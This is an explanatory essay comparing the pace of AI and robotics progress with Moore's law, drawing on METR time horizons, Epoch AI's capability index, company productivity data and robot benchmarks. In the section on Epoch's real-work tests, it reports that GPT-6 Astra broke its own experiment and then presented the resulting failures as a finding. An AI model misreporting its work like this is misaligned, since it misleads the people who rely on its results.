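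METR accepts much of this. It says on its method page that its tasks are much cleaner than real work, and that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. These are good reasons not to read a 27-hour horizon as three days of an employee's work. They would affect the comparison with Moore's law only if performance were also improving more slowly on messy work than on METR's tasks.

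Progress may be faster on METR's tasks than on other work. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can check the answer, as it can on METR's tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two tests in the November report that are harder to check. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these tests and was not surprised by the results. The results show that models are weaker at work that needs judgement, but two tests at one date are not enough to estimate a growth rate.

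Witkin considers the way METR collected its human times a much more serious problem. METR's largest source of tasks was a collection called HCAST, for which 140 engineers, recruited mainly through METR employees' contacts, made 563 attempts. The original study used 97 of the tasks and 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. METR paid people by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly, although it also paid bonuses for finishing quickly. If people padded their times by the same proportion on every task, every horizon would lengthen by that proportion. Padding would exaggerate growth only if it were proportionally greater on long tasks than on short ones.

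Witkin's other concern is that models may have trained on the answers. He traced 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original study and found that 11 had public solutions. METR later tested for this by leaving out every public task, about 15% of its January 2026 set. Most 50% horizons changed by only 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of that drop came from five AI research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

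### AI at work inside OpenAI and Google

In 2026 two AI companies published figures on how often AI completes the work that their own staff give it, which is less artificial than a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the company's agents raised their success rate on research tasks from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

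The agents' success rates varied with the kind of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a long time to correct.

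Putting these percentages into METR's formula gives a rough comparison. With 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale, the March figures imply a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and the October figures imply about 2.2 hours. At that rate, the horizon doubles roughly every five months, or grows about fivefold a year, which is slower than METR's latest trend but far faster than Moore's law.

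The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, concentrates on the 80% level and reaches a much less impressive result. He finds that AI completes 80% of tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google, which published a similar chart for a single period when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. The 80% horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. He had little Anthropic data, partly because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

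Part of the gap arises because the companies and METR count different people's time. A specialist who already knows a project can be up to ten times faster than the outsiders METR times, according to an estimate Naam cites. Allowing for the full factor of ten would leave gaps of about threefold and fourfold. Naam's comparison also relies on a predicted rather than measured METR horizon for the newest models.

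Naam's 16-minute figure for OpenAI is longer than the company's own because he adjusted for failures that may not have been the AI's fault. He assumes that researchers sometimes gave agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and that the agents' tools sometimes broke. Such failures lower the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. Suppose 15% of the requests given to the invented model from the earlier table were infeasible. To succeed on 80% of all requests, it would have to succeed on 94% of the feasible ones. Its 80% horizon would fall from 30 minutes to under 8, while its 50% horizon would fall only from 120 minutes to 84. If more than a fifth of requests were infeasible, the model could not reach 80% at any task length. Naam reports that his conclusions hardly change across the plausible range of adjustments, but nobody outside the companies can check how many of the requests were feasible.

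OpenAI's published percentages give some support to his claim about slow growth. The rough curves that gave a five-month doubling at 50% success put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. That is about 1.6-fold growth a year, not much faster than Moore's law. This is weak evidence because the curves extrapolate from two data points per month to tasks about ten times shorter. But if the pattern is real, agents are improving quickly on long tasks while still failing a persistent share of short ones, and METR's assumption that horizons at every success rate follow a similar trend would not hold for everyday work.

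The companies' data also have a selection problem, because researchers decide which tasks to give an agent and may hand over harder ones as the agents improve. Two tasks that would each take a person 15 minutes can differ greatly in how well the instructions describe the goal. If the requests became vaguer between March and October, the success rate at a given task length would have risen more slowly than the agents' ability. If researchers instead learned which tasks suit an agent, the rate would have risen faster than the agents' ability.

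## Combined benchmark scores and whether AI progress has sped up

A time horizon depends on one organisation's set of tasks, most of them in software. Researchers also combine the results of many benchmarks into a single score to track AI over several years and across more subjects.

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that systems score too high for the benchmark to tell them apart. Researchers then switch to harder tests, so a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may have few tests in common. Averaging each model's available scores would be misleading, because 20% on a very hard exam can reflect more ability than 60% on an easy one.

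### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) relies on item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the score climbs around that point. For example, the programming test WeirdML and the puzzle test ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ:

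| Capability (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models of similar ability more sharply, but only within a narrow range, so it saturates sooner.

Epoch AI estimates every model's capability and every test's difficulty and slope together from the scores, using tests that several models have taken to put the rest on the same scale. Suppose a hypothetical model A scores 50% on an old test and 12% on a new one, and both tests have a slope of 0.1. The new test is then 20 points harder than the old one. If model B scores 73% on the new test and never took the old one, its capability is 10 points above the new test's difficulty and so 30 points above A's.

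The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding ten points to every model and every benchmark would leave the predictions unchanged. To fix the scale, Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so a trend over time can come only from the scores.

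On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI announced a Bayesian version of the ECI by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry. Epoch AI had previously estimated the uncertainty by recalculating the index on 500 resampled versions of the data. The Bayesian version starts with a very wide range of possible values for each capability and difficulty, then gives more weight to the values that better explain the scores. A model's ECI is the average of the resulting distribution, and its 90% interval covers the middle 90%. The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so erratic benchmarks count for less. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end are little help in estimating ability.

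### Six points a year, then fourteen

Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the models that set a new ECI record on release, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for earlier kinds of model. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

The record scores of non-reasoning models rose 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The record scores of reasoning models have risen 14 points a year. The reasoning line also began almost five points above the non-reasoning line, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier rate.

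These lines are based on only 10 and 13 models, and each score is uncertain. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. That interval is 6.5 points wide, equal to more than five months of progress at 14 points a year.

For mid-November 2026, the line predicted a record of 168, with a 90% interval from about 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, according to that week's issue of The Epoch Brief. That score is at the upper edge of the interval and about five months ahead of the line. However, Epoch AI had changed its method only days earlier. The record had also been below the line at the start of September, when the line had risen to about 165 and no model had yet beaten Claude Fable 5's score from June. Results from a few months can therefore look like either a slowdown or a leap.

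### Why a straight line can match exponential growth

A line that rises 14 points a year looks unimpressive beside time horizons that grow tenfold. Yet the two can describe the same progress, because METR and Epoch AI use the same S-shaped curve. Taking the logarithm of the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, turns both curves into simple differences:

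METR: ln(odds) = β × (ln h − ln t)

Epoch AI: ln(odds) = α × (C − D)

Here h is the model's time horizon and t is the time the task takes a person. The two equations match if a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of its length. In that case, capability rises linearly with the logarithm of the horizon, so each doubling of the horizon adds the same number of points.

The published trends imply that each doubling of the 50% time horizon corresponds to a gain of roughly four or five points. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or 3.3 doublings a year, so 14 points a year comes to about four points per doubling. METR's January estimate for models released since 2023 is a doubling every 131 days, which comes to five points. METR has found that 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates on its tasks, so the same gain should also roughly double the 80% horizon.

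The ECI itself has no growth factor to compare with Moore's law. Going from 150 to 164 is a 9% rise because Epoch AI chose to put GPT-5 at 150. If it had chosen 50, the same 14-point gain would be a 28% rise. It is also uncertain whether ten points near the bottom of the scale represent as much progress as ten points near the top.

### An index that grows more slowly than Moore's law

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) builds an index that has a growth factor. It works like a stock market index and covers 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset, such as translating a particular collection of English sentences into German. The index rises when a system improves on a record or when researchers introduce a new benchmark. Benchmarks with more contributions have more weight. Because new benchmarks keep entering, the index can continue to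 grow after old ones saturate.

Douglas and Verstyuk compared it with other measures of research, and with the computing power installed in the United States:

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and patents, over the long run | 10 years | 1.07 times |
| Index of benchmark records | 2.5 to 3 years | 1.26 to 1.32 times |
| Computing power | about 2 years | about 1.41 times |

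On this index, AI has improved more slowly than Moore's law. To explain why research grows so much more slowly than the computing behind it, Douglas and Verstyuk borrowed a standard formula from economics:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is research output, K is computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is a constant that sets the scale. (This α is unrelated to the slope in the ECI.) In textbook economics, the exponent of each input equals its share of a business's income. Research organisations spend about 80% of their income on staff, which leaves an α of about 0.2 for computing. Doubling computing power then multiplies output by 2 to the power 0.2, or only 1.15. Output therefore doubles after five doublings of computing power, which take ten years at two years each, as with papers and patents. Growth in the number of researchers would make output grow faster.

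The formula fits the long-run data reasonably well, though the benchmark index supplied only 14 yearly observations. The formula also assumes that a constant share of all computing goes to AI, which Douglas and Verstyuk doubt. They note that Nvidia's revenue equaled 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. If the compute available for AI instead doubled every six months, as the compute used in training runs did after 2010, an exponent of 0.2 would make output double every two and a half years, which is close to the measured growth of the index.

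Douglas and Verstyuk's index is weak evidence about how fast the best models are improving now, because it measures the accumulation of records in a field, many of them on small academic tests, and the paper appeared too early to reflect most of the progress since reasoning models arrived. The paper's more useful result is its estimate that a large increase in compute brings only a modest increase in research unless skilled labour grows too.

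### Testing for an acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested whether progress had really sped up or only looked that way on a chart. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML results. Because the time horizon is on a logarithmic scale, an acceleration in that measure means its doubling time is shrinking.

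Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a particular date. It fitted each curve to the early data only and checked how well the curve predicted the next six months. It then added one more model to the early data and repeated the test until the data ran out. This guards against choosing a complicated curve just because it fits past data closely.

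For three of the four measures, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted well, so the test cannot distinguish a single change of pace from a continuing acceleration. The two have very different implications for forecasts. After a single change, AI would follow a new exponential path, but if progress keeps accelerating, any exponential forecast would be too low.

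The WeirdML index showed no acceleration. On that test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Developers have not trained models as heavily for these conditions. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change. The other three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

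### METR's study of Anthropic

The April study used released models. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

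METR measured progress on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Considering everything it had seen, METR thought the true figure could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

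The result depends on how METR analysed the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of handling the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that the two indexes also differ in content, with more coding and agent tasks in Anthropic's and more weight on advanced mathematics in Epoch AI's.

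The estimated speed-up also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. In the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic had estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, accepts that someone looking only at released models could argue that there was one jump and no lasting change of pace.

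Epoch AI's public scores give a rough check. Anthropic's best score rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, about 13 points a year. By June 2026 it had reached 162.5, a rise of about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. However, about a fifth of this later gain came from catching up with OpenAI. Anthropic's best released model was more than three points behind OpenAI's in October 2025 and slightly ahead by June, and over those months Anthropic's best score rose almost 16 points while the overall record rose 12. A company can speed up by catching up even if the frontier moves at the same pace as before.

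### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025.

Staff estimates of the speed-up are much higher. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier, when they were using an older model. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little thought and because faster individuals do not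 make a whole company faster by the same amount. Under Douglas and Verstyuk's formula, with an exponent of 0.8 on labour, researchers who were truly 12 times as productive would produce about seven times as much research even with no extra compute, whereas METR measured a doubling.

Spending is the main rival explanation. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, and METR (2026) noted in July that nobody can credit faster progress to AI without also estimating what other inputs contributed. But inputs that grow at a steady rate should produce steady progress, so an acceleration requires some input to have started growing faster. METR is confident that training compute, the most obvious candidate, did not. The remaining candidates are compute for experiments, purchased data, additional staff, and better algorithms that people found without AI's help.

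Another possible explanation is a one-off gain from reinforcement learning. Developers could increase the compute for it very quickly while it was a small part of their training budgets, but not once it is a large part. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, therefore predicted that progress would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027. In November, METR still estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, with no sign yet of the predicted slowdown. This is some evidence against a purely temporary boost, although progress could still slow in 2027.

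Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from settling the question. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. The 80% figure is therefore the judgement of informed people whose reasoning the public can only partly follow, and the speed-up itself is better supported than its cause.

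METR also found no clear sign that algorithms, compute or data would hold Anthropic back over the following 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding because it had changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the study. Further automation could make progress faster still. However, METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and AP reports that METR cautioned that messier work may not have sped up as much.

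### High scores and real work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six leading models on messier work that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The researchers graded the results against the requirements they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% means that the organisation could safely hand over the task. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

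Hong and her co-workers stress that a score of 65% does not mean that AI can do 65% of the job. They would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it, and someone would still have had to find and fix the mistakes. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style to follow. In general, the models did better on coding and data analysis than on work that needed judgement.

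In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores. None met the standard for an employee.

These results show how capable AI is, not how fast it is improving. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the average score could stay near 65% while AI takes over more of the work. A better measure of progress would track how many tasks have been removed and what share of staff time they used to take.

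## How fast robots are improving

The tests described so far cover what AI can do on a computer. Robots also have to sense their surroundings and move objects, and researchers have measured progress at this much less thoroughly. In Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* (October 2026), the writer admits to not knowing how quickly robots are improving and doubts that anyone else does.

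### What to measure in a robot

Several properties of a robot could each have their own growth rate:

- Success rate is the share of attempts at a set task that the robot completes. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, reports 95% for folding T-shirts and shorts but 75% for harder items such as jeans.
- Speed usually means speed relative to a person. Epoch AI finds that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. However, a robot that works 20 hours a day can match a person's eight-hour shift at two-fifths of the person's speed.
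- Time between failures is how long the robot works before someone has to step in. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who co-founded a maker of factory robots, found that customers wanted at least six months. They rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got lost or fell down stairs.
- Range is the number of tasks the robot can do. It depends on transfer, which means using a skill on objects and in rooms the robot has not met before.
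- Price is the cost of one robot, ideally at a fixed level of ability.

Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, says developers must choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many tasks, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*.

### Moravec's argument from computing power

If a robot's ability depended mainly on its computer, Moore's law would also predict how fast robots improve. Moravec argued roughly this in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*. He thought adequate mechanical bodies already existed and robots lacked only a powerful enough computer. To estimate how powerful it had to be, he started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it well and he knew from his own work how much computing it took to do the retina's job.

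The retina watches about a million small regions of the image and checks each one for edges or movement about ten times a second. An efficient program needs at least 100 instructions for each check. Matching the retina therefore takes:

1,000,000 regions × 10 checks × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second

Moravec estimated that matching the retina's processing would take 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry, so scaling by weight gives about 75 million MIPS for the brain, which he rounded up to 100 million.

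A home computer in 2008 ran at about 10,000 MIPS, which Moravec compared to the brain of a guppy. A human-scale computer would have to be 10,000 times as powerful, which is a little over 13 doublings. He expected this to take 20 or 30 years, which implies a doubling every 18 to 27 months, close to Moore's law. He predicted that robots with 20,000 MIPS and the mind of a lizard would do simple chores by 2010, and that robots would reach human-level intelligence by 2040.

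His own experience supported the link between computing power and robots' ability. Robots with 10 MIPS could follow a few chosen landmarks along a fixed route, and those with 100 MIPS could build two-dimensional maps and navigate an office on their own. At 5,000 MIPS, his company's factory vehicles navigated with three-dimensional maps. The estimate for the whole brain is much weaker, because it assumes that a gram of brain does as much computing as a gram of retina, whatever its function.

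Moravec also said it would count against his view if robots still lacked skills once they had enough computing power. His forecast for 2010 comes close to such a case. He expected robots to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Ordinary desktop computers had passed 10,000 MIPS by 2008, so the computing power arrived roughly on schedule. Robots now do some vacuuming and delivery, but when Epoch AI surveyed the field in 2026, it found no robot that had taken a trash bag out of an indoor bin and closed it.

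### Moravec's paradox

Moravec is better known for observing that perception and movement are harder for machines than reasoning. Lambert (2023) points out in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?* that ChatGPT arrived before robots that work in the home. In Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, says that robots can do acrobatics that are very difficult for people, but that picking up a Coke can is very hard for them.

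Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution. Animals have spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, while arithmetic played no part in their survival. People therefore recognise a face without effort and calculate slowly, although recognising the face takes far more computing. If he is right, faster computers would eventually remove the difficulty. Lambert is less sure, because the paradox is an observation without a theory behind it. A language model can help plan a robot's actions, but it doesn't determine the voltages sent to the motors.

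The disagreement matters for any comparison with Moore's law. If computing holds robots back, they should improve as chips do. Otherwise, faster chips will help only a little.

### Computing, data, hands and batteries

Early evidence on whether faster computers improve robots was mixed. After visiting the robotics company Willow Garage around the start of the 2010s, a writer for the Foresight Institute reported that staff thought the main limit was software, and did not debate whether to hire another person or buy the robot a bigger computer. But one of their vision programs took 13 seconds per image on a standard processor and handled 60 images a second on a graphics chip. This 780-fold gain made the robot's vision faster than a person's in some respects, although it didn't recognise any more objects.

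Today the shortage of training data looks more serious. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) reports that developers train language models on trillions of tokens, whereas the largest robot datasets hold at most about a million episodes, each a recording of one attempt at a task. An episode contains much more information than a token, so comparing the two counts exaggerates the gap. But language developers could take much of their text from the internet, while roboticists usually have to record their own data, often with a person steering the robot by remote control. Simulation is cheaper, but it often fails to reproduce how real objects behave.

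In September 2026 Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid (human-shaped) robots, tested its Helix 2.5 system in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes that were not used in training. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, the robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels and put them away, and make a bed. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports a success rate of 56%, against 9% for a version that had not first trained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour. Figure kept the other training conditions the same, so the additional data raised the success rate about sixfold.

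Training data can sometimes make up for missing hardware. The roboticist who devised the "Humanoid Olympics", a set of difficult household chores, expected that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensors. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he said that Physical Intelligence had managed both with cameras alone, by training on more demonstrations.

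Other limits are mechanical. Harvey, in *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test*, points out that a robot whose gripper is too wide for a shirt sleeve will fail however good its software is. More complicated hands also bring problems. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports mid-2026 results for the company's system on two kinds of robot. With simple two-fingered grippers, its success rates ranged from 74% to 90%. With five-fingered hands, it unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but succeeded only 32–44% of the time on four other tasks, such as screwing the bulb in or tying a trash bag. The tasks differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison of hands.

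Batteries limit how long a robot can work. The best four-legged robots last two hours on a charge, and wheeled ones last 10 to 20 hours but cope badly with rough ground. The price of lithium batteries has fallen far more slowly than the price of computing, and a cheaper battery doesn't necessarily store more energy for its weight. Robot hands and motors may well improve more slowly than chips, but there doesn't seem to be comparable long-run data showing by how much.

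Computing still matters, partly because the newest software needs so much of it. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, GPT-6 Astra can control a robot arm directly but pauses for seconds between movements, and it is far too large to run on the robot itself. Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google DeepMind's newest robot system, also runs on remote servers, which delays its commands. Moravec's idea that a robot is limited by the computer it can carry therefore still applies to these systems, although remote servers can get around this limit where a short delay does no harm.

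### Fourteen tasks

Epoch AI's 2026 survey gives the broadest picture of the abilities of autonomous robots, which sense, decide and act without step-by-step human control. For each of 14 tasks, the researchers looked for the best robot of any shape and graded its readiness on a five-point scale. At the lowest grade, "early research", robots have shown only fragments of the task. At the next two grades, they can do the task in the lab, first with severe limits and then with reasonable reliability. At the top two, they are deployed, first in small pilots and then in full commercial use.

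| Task | Grade | Best evidence in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot positions one type of plank, and a person drives the screws |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Robots grill meat and make a sandwich, but none has shown that it can learn new recipes from a few examples |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | 100% success with four rigid connectors in easy reach, at 27 seconds each |
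| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits in lab | A robot turns a key about 5 times slower than a person |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | A robot works at half human speed or better but pours water on leaves and the floor |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Robots load dishwashers and wipe surfaces, but none does the whole job |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | A one-armed robot carries a bag out of a building about 10 times slower than a person |
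| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | Over 95% accuracy for an hour, at a quarter of human speed |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts, and 99.4% on napkins over 24 hours |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | A robot makes beds and puts things away in unfamiliar homes, often after a failed first try |
| Transport a person in a building | Pilot deployment | Self-driving wheelchairs at Tokyo's Narita Airport |
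| Deliver food | Pilot deployment | Wheeled robots and drones serve small zones in a few cities |
| Pick and place varied items | Production deployment | Warehouse robots with over 99% reliability, near or above human speed |
| Navigate underwater | Production deployment | A $45,000 robot inspects at depths of up to 300 metres |

Robots do best where people can arrange the surroundings to suit them, as in a warehouse, or where small errors do little harm. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room but not when reaching for a glass. Epoch AI considers transfer the main bottleneck, because developers usually train a robot for one task in one place, and success there is little evidence that it can handle other objects or rooms.

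Epoch AI's survey of 14 robot tasks covers a single date, so it can't give a growth rate, and parts of it are already out of date. AI CERTs describes a ten-hour contest in May 2026 in which a Figure robot sorted 12,732 packages and a human intern sorted 12,924. In the demonstration that Epoch AI reviewed, a Figure robot had been about four times slower than an average worker. That suggests a large gain in speed, though the two tests may have involved different packages and handling, and the contest had only one human competitor. If Epoch AI graded the same 14 tasks every year, it would produce a much better record of progress than scattered demonstrations do.

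### A factory pilot and a simulated humanoid

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that Gemini Robotics 2.5 had worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes how Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, did the job. It took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them on trays in the order each car needed, succeeding 96% of the time.

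Whether a 96% success rate is good enough depends on how often failures are acceptable. In a pilot at a BMW plant in South Carolina, a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 an hour. At that pace, a robot with a 96% success rate would fail about every 21 minutes. At 99.9%, which roboticists told Epoch AI the best warehouse robots may reach, it would fail about every 14 hours. Working 20 hours a day for six months without a failure would take a success rate of about 99.9996%. Not every failure stops work, because a robot can often pick up a part it has dropped. Still, going from 96% to 99.9% would require cutting failures by a factor of 40, and DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the last 4% to be difficult.

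In the lab, DeepMind tested the system on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow and moving liquid with a pipette. It reported success rates 30–100% higher, depending on the task, and movements 20–30% faster than those of the previous version, released four months earlier in July. These gains can't sensibly be converted into a yearly rate, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. If a success rate doubled every four months, it would rise eightfold in a year, but a task that began at 36% would pass 100% within six months.

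The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published the second test on 25 November. It had general-purpose language models control a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera on its head. Laurente-Ticong explains in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that each model wrote and ran programs to direct the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model could practise a task five times and save notes before attempting it in new scenes with different room layouts and lighting.

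GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of nine models, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts at ten household and industrial tasks. All nine models got full marks for steering the robot through a warehouse, but none put any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed a total of five dishes in the rack. Robots moved boxes to a shelf only by pressing them between their palms, without closing their fingers. Epoch AI found the same division between navigation and handling among physical robots.

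The test also allows an unusually fair comparison over time, because successive models from the same company took it under the same conditions. Scores are out of 100 and include credit for partly finished tasks.

| Older model | Score | Newer model | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.1 | GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 20.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 28.4 |

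OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the gain in the first row took less than three months. That is very fast progress, but only in directing a robot that can already balance. In July 2026, Anthropic found in tests that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a trained controller.

The interface through which a model controls a robot can matter as much as the model. Laurente-Ticong describes how the evaluator Robocurve asked Astra to stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. After Robocurve let Astra adjust its speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10 and took 4 minutes, and the average AI cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13. Someone comparing robots from two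 different years could easily mistake such changes for better AI.

### Records that cover more than one year

Repeated robot races show the improvement most clearly. The winner of the first Beijing half-marathon for humanoids, in April 2025, took about 2 hours 40 minutes. Scientific American reported that in 2026 a robot from the phone maker Honor finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds, which is faster than the human record and about 3.2 times as fast as the 2025 winner. At the World Humanoid Robot Games, also in Beijing, the best time for 100 metres fell from more than 20 seconds in 2025 to 8.86 seconds in 2026, which is at least 2.2 times as fast.

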